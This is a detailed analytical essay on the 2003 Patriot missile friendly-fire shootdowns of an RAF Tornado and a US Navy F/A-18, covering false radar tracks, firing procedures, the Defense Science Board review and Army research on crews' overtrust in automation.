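The board made 12 recommendations, mostly about the aircraft and the airspace. The published ones include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added a challenge-and-reply IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning that would work in all types of failure. These measures would reduce the number of aircraft flying without working IFF. The British had no authority over Patriot's software or training, so they could only send their report to the American boards and ask liaison officers to follow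 up.

### Why waiting might have saved the Tornado

The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 "as its flight path changed". The computer had matched the Tornado to a missile partly because of its flight profile, beginning when the aircraft started to descend. To land, the Tornado would have had to slow down, level off and line up with the runway. Each of those changes would have made it look less like an anti-radiation missile, which has to keep heading for the radar it is attacking.

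"Probably" is a fair word here. The criteria were so broad that the Tornado might have kept meeting them for some time, and the IFF would not have replied however long the crew waited. But the board had the flight data and understood how the criteria worked, so its judgement is better than a guess made in hindsight.

Waiting was also dangerous from the crew's point of view. If the missile had been real, each second would have brought it closer to their radar and left less time for a second shot. Their training had taught them to fire early. As a compromise, they could have fired, kept watching the track and used "hold fire" to destroy their own missile if the label changed. The Ministry of Defence does not mention any attempt to do so.

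### One minute or ten seconds

How realistic a delay was depends on how much time the crew had. The board said they had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Hawley, writing for the Army Research Laboratory in 2007, said they had less than 10 seconds. Neither says exactly when that period began or ended.

The figures may well describe different intervals. The board's minute seems to be the time available, from the appearance of the missile symbol to the last moment at which firing would still have protected the battery. Hawley's 10 seconds could be the time the crew took. If so, the figures are consistent, and the crew fired well before it had to. This would fit the board's complaint that doctrine pushed crews to fire early, and its belief that they could have waited.

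Hawley's wording does not quite support that reading, however. Hawley gives the 10 seconds as an example of how short "engagement decision time lines" are, in a passage about whether a new battalion command post could make decisions fast enough. That sounds like the time available to decide, which would put Hawley and the board in direct conflict. But Hawley's sentence is about ballistic missiles, and the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the sentence may not have been a careful statement about this case.

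The board's estimate of the time available deserves more weight than Hawley's 10 seconds, because it was a formal finding by investigators reconstructing this one engagement, while Hawley mentioned the figure in passing. But Hawley's team had read the classified American reports, so the 10 seconds probably correspond to something in the record.

The two figures imply different ways of avoiding the accident. A jet flying at 250 metres per second, a plausible speed for a returning Tornado, covers 15 kilometres in a minute but only 2.5 kilometres in 10 seconds. With a minute, the crew could have watched for a change of course and perhaps called the neighbouring battery. The jet's path would hardly have changed in 10 seconds, so the crew would have had to reject the target based on what they already knew.

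### What could have justified a refusal

The crew had no piece of evidence that plainly contradicted the label. They would have had to put together several weaker clues.

The track's history may have been the most useful clue. In McCarthy's timeline, the battery detected ZG710 when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, before the descent that triggered the missile label. If so, an operator who called up the past flight path might have seen an object cruising like an aircraft before the system classified it as a missile. But McCarthy based the timeline on the Ministry of Defence's summary, which gives no time for the first detection, so the crew may not have seen the Tornado until the missile symbol appeared.

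The flight path also gave reason to doubt that the track was a missile. It was in friendly airspace, heading towards a coalition air base at the speed and height published for returning aircraft. A second Tornado was flying the same mission, and if its IFF was working, the battery might have seen it as a friendly aircraft on much the same route. The public record does not show whether the crew knew the return procedures or noticed the second Tornado.

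The crew might also have asked where the missile had come from. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, so a real one would suggest that a hostile aircraft was within range. But the crew did not have the wider air picture needed to look for it.

These clues would mainly have helped an operator who already suspected that the label could be wrong. The board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

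The board described the crew as "fully trained", Flight International (2004) as "newly trained", and a May 2004 press report preserved in the AI Incident Database as inexperienced. All three could be true, because a crew could complete all the required training and still be very new to the job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) estimated in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a new officer could qualify to run a Patriot engagement station in about eight months and an enlisted operator in about nine.

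### Whether any test had posed the problem

No known public test from before the war examined how crews would handle a case like ZG710. Such a test would have had to show crews a friendly jet with a dead transponder, which the computer labelled as an anti-radiation missile. The crews would have needed to have no direct link to the battalion and to have authority to fire in self-defence. The test would also have had to record how many crews held fire, and why.

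Green Flag and the 1996 operational test had each covered only part of it, and crew certification did not cover the rest. Experts interviewed for *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) compared Table VIII, the entry-level standard for Patriot crews, to a learner's permit. A crew certified at that level could manage normal situations, "where things are as they appear to be", but might struggle with harder ones. Hawley and Mares identify Table VIII as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry considered inadequate for such a lethal weapon. They do not say how many false nominations, if any, the certification scenarios contained.

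## The Navy F/A-18 and the false missile tracks

Ten days after the loss of the Tornado, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This accident was less surprising than the first because Patriot units had spent weeks seeing missiles that did not exist, and commanders had already changed the firing procedure to prevent another mistake.

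### False tracks in Jordan and Kuwait

Soon after the television reporter Robert Riggs and his team reached Camp Virginia in Kuwait in February 2003, they saw soldiers in a battalion's operations centre watching the symbol of a ballistic missile coming from Iraq. An employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. If they were right, the computer had misclassified a real aircraft as a missile.

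More often, the screen showed a missile or aircraft where there was none. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which summarises Riggs's later reporting, reports hundreds of false tracks before and during the invasion. Soldiers had only cell phones to check a track with another battery, and the phones often did not work. One officer in the battalion wrote daily reports about the problem for higher command. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, whose colleague could not even reproduce the false tracks for training.

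According to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), which retells a CBS broadcast, the system sometimes corrected its own error, so crews did not have to reject every one of the hundreds of false tracks. Nobody has published how many of those tracks the system put forward as targets.

A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Riggs learned this from an internal Army report that John Pike, of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, found on a Fort Bliss website in November 2003, before the Army deleted it. According to the report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about the tracks, and a warning could have reduced the problem. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper dated 19 September, within six months of the invasion, contains a similar complaint about units throughout the region. A packet of lessons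 learned accompanied that paper, and Riggs's document may have come from the packet, so the two complaints may be a single admission.

It is less clear how much a warning would have helped the crews. The battalion in Kuwait soon saw many false tracks itself and still could not reliably tell them from real missiles. Earlier notice would mainly have given engineers more time to find the cause.

The information paper also lists a failure to receive ballistic missile early warning over two communications networks. This weakened one of the few checks that could expose a false track, because the absence of a launch warning is good evidence that there is no missile only if warnings reliably get through.

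False tracks also made crews doubt real missiles. On 20 March, a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait, and a soldier in the engagement control station told Riggs's team that he had wondered at first whether it was real. Crews had good reason to doubt a missile symbol, but also to believe it, because Patriot destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that it engaged during the war, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

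### The standby procedure

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, the Army psychologist, thinks commanders wanted a "second look" at each target before a launch.

The effect of an order to make the launchers ready depended on the mode:

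| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves the target |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at a target in the queue unless somebody stops it |

The standby procedure made automatic mode resemble a confirm mode, because a person had to take the launchers off standby before anything could fire. But an officer who only wanted to be ready while examining a track had to give the same order as one who wanted to destroy it. The second look could protect a friendly aircraft only if the officer finished it before giving that order.

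### The night of 2 April

White, 30, flew from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns. His father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, told Riggs that the only warning the Navy pilots had received was the news about the Tornado. Nobody had told them that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

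White and another F/A-18 pilot were returning to the ship when they passed near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. An early Central Command statement, quoted in AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003), put the loss at about 11:30 p.m., while Riggs places it just after midnight. The Patriots were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced through the area. Intelligence briefings that Riggs attended before the war had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical-armed missiles, so the crews expected to see a missile symbol near Karbala.

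Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* together give this sequence:

1. One Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre.
2. The centre designated the aircraft's flight path as a missile track.
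3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops nearby.
4. The centre ordered the second battery to launch status.
5. Two Patriot missiles launched.

Riggs identifies the second battery as Echo Battery, which he had accompanied into Iraq but left before that night. His account relies on unnamed sources, who told him that Echo's screens showed a highly credible missile, unlike any false track the crew had seen, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. An officer at the battalion centre told Echo to bring its launchers up, and they fired automatically before the crew could check the track's data.

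According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or had forgotten in the rush.

The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News, quoting Central Command's summary, instead reported that the centre ordered the battery to launch status, which fits Hawley's account better. Ordering a launch means accepting the target, but an officer may order launchers to ready while still deciding. If Hawley is right, nobody gave the specific approval that the second look was supposed to require.

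Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not say which ones or how. By contrast, the British Ministry of Defence said the crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with the rules of engagement. On 2 April commanders had an extra safeguard in place, but the soldiers apparently misunderstood or bypassed it under pressure. This weakens the argument, which one could make after the Tornado accident, that better rules would have been enough.

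White radioed that he saw the two launches as a pair of white flashes in his night-vision equipment, Navy officials told his father. White tried to evade the missiles, but they hit his aircraft less than 10 seconds later. The other F/A-18 returned safely. According to Riggs's sources, the engagement looked like a successful interception of a ballistic missile on the Patriot screens, and the crews were euphoric.

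### Three reports of the same missile

Central Command found that the matching reports had made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that they faced a real missile. The two batteries used the same type of radar and similar software, and the centre relied on what they sent, so the matching reports were weaker evidence than reports from different kinds of sensor would have been.

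Suppose each battery has a 1% chance of displaying a false missile at a given moment. If the errors are independent, both will display one 0.01% of the time. If whatever causes the error at one battery always causes it at the other, both will display one 1% of the time, and the second report adds no evidence that the missile is real. The true figures for Patriot are unknown, but its errors were probably far from independent, because a jet that met the missile criteria at one battery might well meet them at the next, and interference between two radars could affect both.

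The crews needed evidence from outside the Patriot system, such as a report from a controller who knew where the two Navy jets were. There is no public sign that they received any in time.

### A false track or a misclassified aircraft?

In Hawley's account, radar interference created the false missile track, and the battery fired at the position where the computer predicted the missile would be. The PAC-3 interceptor it used destroys a target by hitting it and turns on its own radar seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft, which Hawley describes as being in the wrong place at the wrong time.

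Central Command, by contrast, said that the operators had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Riggs's sources gave a similar account and added that the battalion centre was displaying both the missile track and a second target that the computer labelled unknown. Two Navy jets were in the area, so one may have been the "missile" and the other the unknown. A false track separate from both jets should have produced three symbols, unless the jets were close enough together to appear as one.

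Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism that combines parts of both accounts. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* (2004), he suggested that two Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft could together create a false missile track.

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. If a second radar nearby is operating in the same way, its pulse can also bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar slightly later. The first radar's computer may treat this late echo as an answer to its own pulse and conclude that there is another object farther away. In Postol's geometry, the error in distance is

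*(ct + r) / 2*,

where *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time between the two pulses and *r* is the extra distance that the second pulse travels. The computer divides by two because it assumes that the pulse went out and back.

In Postol's example, the second echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a 15-kilometre trip out and back, so the false object appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. It also appears higher, because it lies farther along the same upward line of sight. A jet 20 kilometres from the radar and 9 kilometres up would produce a false object 35 kilometres away and almost 16 kilometres up. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of an Iraqi short-range ballistic missile.

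This would explain why false tracks were common in Kuwait, where many Patriot radars were operating. It would explain the false tracks in Jordan less well if the battery there was the only one in the area. The two radars' timing would also presumably have to stay fairly steady for the computer to build a convincing track from many pulses.

Postol estimated the batteries' positions from an Army briefing slide and had no recordings from their radars. Shortly after the shootdown, he had suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the fault might lie in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals. The later paper is much more detailed, but its title accurately describes it as an informed guess.

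If Postol is right, the rival accounts are more compatible than they seem. The track would be false, because nothing was at the displayed position, but the echo that produced it would have come from a real aircraft. MIT Technology Review's summary of the theory adds that the computer might then have matched the false target with the aircraft. The interceptor's encounter with White's jet would also be less of a coincidence, since the jet and the false missile would lie in the same direction from the radar.

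The cause also determines which checks could have saved White. Riggs's sources said the track's data would have shown whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Checking that data would have exposed an F/A-18 mislabeled as a missile. But a false track like those Postol describes would have had a missile's apparent speed, so the same check would have made a careful operator more confident in the error.

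The evidence that could settle the matter may not exist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and his team had often heard soldiers complain about recorder breakdowns and scarce spares. Postol told The Register that, judging from the British report, the battery that shot down the Tornado seemed to have had no working recorder either. Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley had better access to the Army's findings than the reporters did, but his published essay gives no measurements to support the interference account.

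### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand, a serious formal rebuke, for the tactical director because the director had not ended the engagement after the launch. The board believed there was enough evidence to do so.

Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system.

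White's last radio call supports Hawley's objection. The "hold fire" control could destroy a missile in flight, but if the missiles hit less than 10 seconds after White saw them launch, the director had very little time to notice an unintended launch, work out that the target was false and get an order to the battery.

The order to make the launchers ready is harder to defend, because a tactical director should know which mode the batteries are in. But somebody had designed or approved a procedure in which an order to prepare could fire a missile, and reprimanding one officer would not have fixed that. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Dennis White did not want any, and told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

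### Two reported refusals

Sources Riggs did not name also described two occasions when Patriot crews refused false targets. No published investigation confirms either account.

The first refusal to fire came shortly after White's death. On the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, the symbol for the F/A-18 that had been leading White's changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data more closely, and the pilot survived.

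Alpha's crew may have been more sceptical or more skilled than Echo's, but it also had an easier decision. It was farther to the rear and had more time, while Echo's screens showed a missile about to land on the crew. Alpha's operators had seen the track labelled as an unknown object before the label changed, which gave them a reason to question the new label. If their launchers were on standby, they could hold fire by leaving them that way.

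This is the closest known case to a crew in combat examining the evidence and rejecting a specific false nomination. It is also good evidence that the information on a Patriot screen could sometimes expose an error if the crew had time to read it. But it would be risky to draw broad conclusions from this case without knowing what the data showed or whether Alpha's officers had heard that something had gone wrong farther north.

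The second refusal reportedly happened the next day at Echo Battery. Its radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion centre, so it could not ask for confirmation. It had the authority to fire in those circumstances, but its commanders did not trust the system enough to do so. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, according to Riggs's sources.

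Fifteen missiles at once should have looked suspicious. NBC News reported that Central Command counted only 17 Iraqi missiles fired at Kuwait during the whole war. The crew had also just taken part in killing an American pilot, which would have been another reason for doubt if they knew by then what they had hit.

Echo's commanders made the right decision, but they seem to have made it by distrusting the whole display. If one of the 15 tracks had been a real missile, they would probably have ignored it too. Alpha's officers reportedly looked at a particular track and found a reason to hold fire. That is a more useful skill, because a crew that rejects every track avoids firing at false ones but cannot protect anyone from a real missile.

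### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

In a third incident on 24 March, the day after the loss of the Tornado and before the loss of the F/A-18, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Riggs, who was there, saw a flash of white light and thought Iraqi mortars were attacking.

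The F-16 pilot had made a mistake much like that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A cockpit warning indicated that a radar was targeting the aircraft, and the pilot assumed the radar was an enemy's. Postol told The Register that the American HARM, the type the F-16 fired, was the only anti-radiation missile in the region. If so, the threat the Patriot crew had feared could only have come from its own side.

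According to Government Executive, the crew had left the Patriot in automatic mode to take cover, and the system had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. The magazine does not name a source. If the account is true, nobody was at the consoles to reject the target. It is unclear why the battery did not fire. Its launchers may already have been on standby, but this is not in any public account.

Other pilots had grown afraid of Patriot. David Axe's *Fact* (The National Interest, 2021) draws on *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some pilots released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called airborne controllers for help. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic and pointed out that one fewer radar could now target them.

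### The Air Force takes away the decision

According to The National Interest, after White's death commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which they considered more reliable. Hawley writes that the Air Force also withdrew Patriot's authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller.

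Hawley does not give the date of the order. If Echo Battery had authority to fire at the 15 tracks on 3 April, the order had not yet reached it, or Riggs's sources were wrong about the rules.

The new rule would have stopped the Tornado battery from firing on its own authority, and it let a controller with a wider view of the airspace reject a false nomination. It also made Patriot nearly useless against the missiles it was there to stop, because a battery could easily use up all of the warning time asking for permission. A warning timeline reproduced in Postol's paper shows only three to four minutes between the launch of an Iraqi Al-Samoud missile and its impact, with 30 to 45 seconds of actual warning.

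In Hawley's view, the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot batteries fired no more missiles during the campaign, and there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the new arrangement was never tested against a real attack. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

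## What the Defense Science Board found

The investigations of the two shootdowns covered only what went wrong on those nights. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee that had studied combat identification in the 1990s, conducted the broadest public review of Patriot's performance in the war. Michael Wynne, the acting head of Pentagon acquisition, commissioned the review in June 2003, according to SpaceNews, and a task force worked on it from August 2003 to June 2004. The full report is classified, and the Defense Science Board (2005) released only a summary, *Patriot System Performance*, with three pages of findings.

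### Who the task force heard from

Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, chaired the task force. Its eight other members were mostly consultants or people from defence companies. Michael Eison, from the Army office that develops Patriot, was its government adviser.

According to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), the task force would assess logistics, doctrine, training, personnel management, and operational and material performance. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) added that the task force should understand the causes of all the fratricide incidents. Neither description mentions how the Army had tested the system or its crews before the war.

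The task force heard roughly 40 briefings at seven closed meetings. Eison gave five of the first seven, including one on the friendly-fire investigations, so the early evidence came largely from the office responsible for the weapon. Later speakers came from the Army Inspector General, the Air Force's friendly-fire investigation, Central Command, Raytheon and the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation. One briefing title mentions training, in connection with the move to Patriot's planned successor. None mentions an operational test or crew scores, though a team that evaluates combat identification described its work and may have presented exercise results.

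Even with this access, the task force wrote that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the accidents. Its summary describes the F/A-18 as an aircraft that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile. The Army's air and missile defence command thought electronic interference could have contributed to that shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. The summary does not discuss interference, so it does little to settle whether the missile track was false or was the aircraft, misclassified. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org called the unclassified material "pretty vague", and members of the board declined to explain it to MIT Technology Review.

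### The judgement on missile defence

The task force called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was supposed to defend. The task force counted eight of the engagements as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles hurt anyone or damaged anything. They were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude made the task harder.

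Patriot's nine-out-of-nine record counts only the missiles it engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, the Arms Control Association reported, citing the Army command's history. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the other nine, although it implied that at least three were not heading for anything important. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles. Central Command had earlier credited it with at least ten kills, and Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* could not explain the discrepancy.

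Like the hit rates claimed in 1991, this record does not show whether crews could reject a false target.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but its radars operated amid heavy coalition air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, in 30 days. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units, each roughly a battery, and four coalition countries deployed another 22. Using a rounded total of 60 units, the task force estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many observations, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

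The sortie figure matches a count of 41,404 over 720 hours in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By The Numbers* (2003). Tankers and transports made up about 40% of those flights, and fighters about half. The count is only a rough guide to how many aircraft a Patriot computer could have misclassified as missiles, because it leaves out special operations aircraft and Army helicopters. Not every aircraft flew past every battery, but a battery could track the same aircraft for several minutes and have more than one chance to misclassify it.

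The system's millions of observations help explain why a rare computer error could appear twice in a short war. They explain much less about the crews' performance, because crews could reject a target only after the system had presented it. Two shootdowns in millions of observations is a very low rate, but it would be a high rate if the crews had seen only ten false targets, and nobody has published how many they saw.

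During PAC-3's initial operational test, only one flight mission simulator was available, so testers could examine only one battery at a time, according to the fiscal 2004 entry on Patriot from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. The testers therefore could not have reproduced the situation near Karbala, where two batteries and their battalion centre reinforced one another's mistake. DOT&E recommended one or two more simulators and tests during exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. It had not yet received enough data from the war to evaluate Patriot's combat performance fully.

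### IFF, isolation and automation

One of the three shortfalls the task force identified was the encrypted Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". The task force wrote that the same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. In late 1995, another Defense Science Board task force had told the Pentagon that there was "no crisis" in combat identification. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes Philip Coyle, the former head of Pentagon testing, suggesting that IFF lacked the status of expensive, highly visible weapons programmes.

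The board proposed repairing Mode 4 and adding protections such as safe return corridors. In a July 2003 lessons-learned briefing, the Army had also urged "procedural methods" of identification because electronic methods had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive. As the Tornado shootdown showed, corridors and procedures may not protect an aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile.

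The task force also found that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships could not combine their tracks of aircraft into a common picture, because they lacked the communication links and the means of matching tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", it wrote, and even the link to its battalion headquarters, its closest connection, was sometimes weak. Rules may also have hindered sharing. One briefing from the Center for Naval Analyses dealt with a ban on moving data into and out of the theatre and with regulations that limited the matching of tracks. Coyle told SpaceNews that commanders should at least tell Patriot operators which aircraft were likely to fly overhead.

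The remaining shortfall was Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software". The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But the arrangement was poorly suited to Iraq, where the task force counted about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged.

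The three shortfalls made one another worse, because a crew with unreliable IFF and little outside information had to rely on the computer's label.

### More control and less predictable training

The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, and wanted the software, displays and training changed to allow this. It expected future wars to be harder than Iraq because Patriot might have to defend against aircraft and missiles at the same time.

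Hawley quotes two unclassified extracts from the full report that are more specific. One recommends moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, in which operators understand and control the engagement process. The other calls for simulations that let crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The training recommendation addressed an old problem. Patriot's built-in trainer offered few scenarios, and with repetition soldiers learned where and when the targets would appear. *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012) traces this finding to a 1988 military review. A soldier who had memorised a scenario could score well without learning how to judge an unfamiliar track. The trainer also could not pause or replay a battle, or give automatic feedback. The Army Research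 Institute later developed a computer-based trainer to teach new Patriot crew members how experts handle complex, poorly defined problems.

The task force also considered the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which was supposed to replace Patriot gradually by about 2015. MEADS was expected to give crews a fuller picture of the air through better connections to other systems and three radars per battery, with all-round coverage. The task force warned that the transition would be difficult and advised keeping Patriot in good condition in the meantime. Brooks and colleagues report that by 2012 the Pentagon had decided not to field MEADS.

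### What the public findings establish about testing

The task force explicitly compared pre-war performance with combat only once, when it discussed IFF. Mode 4 had worked badly in exercises, but nobody had acted effectively on those results, and it worked badly again in Iraq.

The task force criticised training that taught operators to trust the software. It published no test score or rejection rate for them and no comparison between their performance in tests and in combat, nor did it claim that tests had overstated their ability. The classified report may contain such evidence, but neither of the published extracts does. The extracts are therefore not proof that crews had passed a realistic test and then failed in combat.

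Other task forces of the same board had criticised operational testing more directly. In reports from 1999 and 2003, cited by Hawley, they found that the Defense Department, and the Army in particular, did not properly prepare the soldiers who took part in tests. Poor preparation makes results hard to interpret, because a mistake may come from the weapon or from a crew that has not learned to use it. It would therefore make a test a poor guide to what crews could do, but it does not suggest that the test overstated their ability.

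### Whether more control would help

Giving operators more control prevents wrong launches only if they use it to reject wrong targets. Suppose crews stop 20% of false nominations in automatic mode, so that 100 false nominations lead to 80 wrong launches. Switching to semi-automatic mode would cut that to 10 if crews stopped 90% of them, but only to 75 if they stopped 25%. The task force published no estimate of the share that crews stop in either mode.

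A mode that required specific approval of the target might have saved the F/A-18, if the tactical director near Karbala meant only to prepare the launchers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed the label and chose to fire, so it would probably have approved the shot if asked again. Hawley later argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The defence analyst Paul Scharre made a similar point to Breaking Defense, using Patriot as an example of "the illusion of human judgment".

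Simulator research from before the war gives reason to doubt that extra authority would have been enough. In experiments summarised by Brooks and colleagues, Adelman and colleagues gave Patriot operators aircraft tracks with conflicting signs of whether they were friendly or hostile, and accuracy varied considerably. In a study of 28 two-person teams, those that had worked together longer did better on tasks they practised routinely, but not on rare, difficult tracks with conflicting information. Communication training did not improve the teams' performance. The order in which clues appeared could also change operators' decisions about the same aircraft.

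These experiments come closer to measuring the relevant skill than anything in the board's summary. But like Green Flag, they were about telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, not doubting a missile label. The published summary of the experiments gives no accuracy rates that could be used to estimate *s*. The effect of order supports the task force's call for better displays, because a screen that shows the computer's conclusion first may influence how an operator reads the rest of the evidence.

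Giving operators more control could also slow their response. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, told SpaceNews that he did not want the accidents to prompt changes that would slow future operations. Coyle thought operators could have more say without much delay. Either could be right, depending on the attack. A crew facing one doubtful track may have 20 seconds to check it, but a crew facing a large salvo may not. To judge the trade-off, the Army would need to know how many false targets crews reject in those seconds and how many real missiles they let through.

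The Army had the means to run such a trial on a large scale. Brooks and colleagues describe a study, published in 1992, in which the Rand Corporation tested almost all of the Army's enlisted Patriot operators with four simulated air battles and a written exam. Rand found that scoring one category higher on the military's aptitude test improved performance at least as much as an extra year of experience. The same kind of study could have measured how often operators rejected false missile tracks if some had been added to the battles.

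## The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

A small team of human-factors specialists at the Army Research Laboratory, led by John Hawley, made the most direct public claim about what pre-war testing missed. The team studied the shootdowns in 2004 and spent several more years tracing their origins. Its account centres on the untested assumption that crews would catch the computer's errors.

### A general's question

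The study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air-defence school. Vane wanted to know how to make operators vigilant at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", as Hawley later recalled. Vane thought Patriot operators had lacked vigilance, taken in too little of what was on their screens, and placed "absolute trust in automation".

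An inattentive operator doesn't look at the track, while an overtrusting one looks at it and believes the label. The known facts of the two shootdowns point mostly to overtrust. The crew that hit the Tornado was watching for missiles and sent an IFF query before firing, and the operators near Karbala grew more confident as matching reports came in. The laboratory nevertheless named its work the Patriot Vigilance project, after Vane's complaint.

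Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of the two nights, because the boards of inquiry had already done that. The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. It briefed Vane in October.

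The written results came out over the next three years. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) mainly reviews earlier research on people and automated machines and covers the shootdowns only briefly. In 2006, Hawley and Mares published a report on designing systems that people can supervise effectively, and Hawley and colleagues published another on training. Hawley's 2007 review covers how the Army tested Patriot in more detail.

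### From automation to automation bias

The team's explanation starts with what it called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate every function they can without working out how this affects the operators, who are left with whatever the computer cannot do. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could reasonably perform them, or how to train for them. They also had not worked out how automation affected the reliability of the crew and computer together.

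The most important task left to the crews was to notice when the computer was wrong. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22, borrowing the phrase from the psychologist James Reason. Engineers give a job to a computer because they expect it to outperform a person, then ask a person to judge when it is performing badly. The work is also dull, and research cited by Hawley and colleagues in 2005 suggests that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

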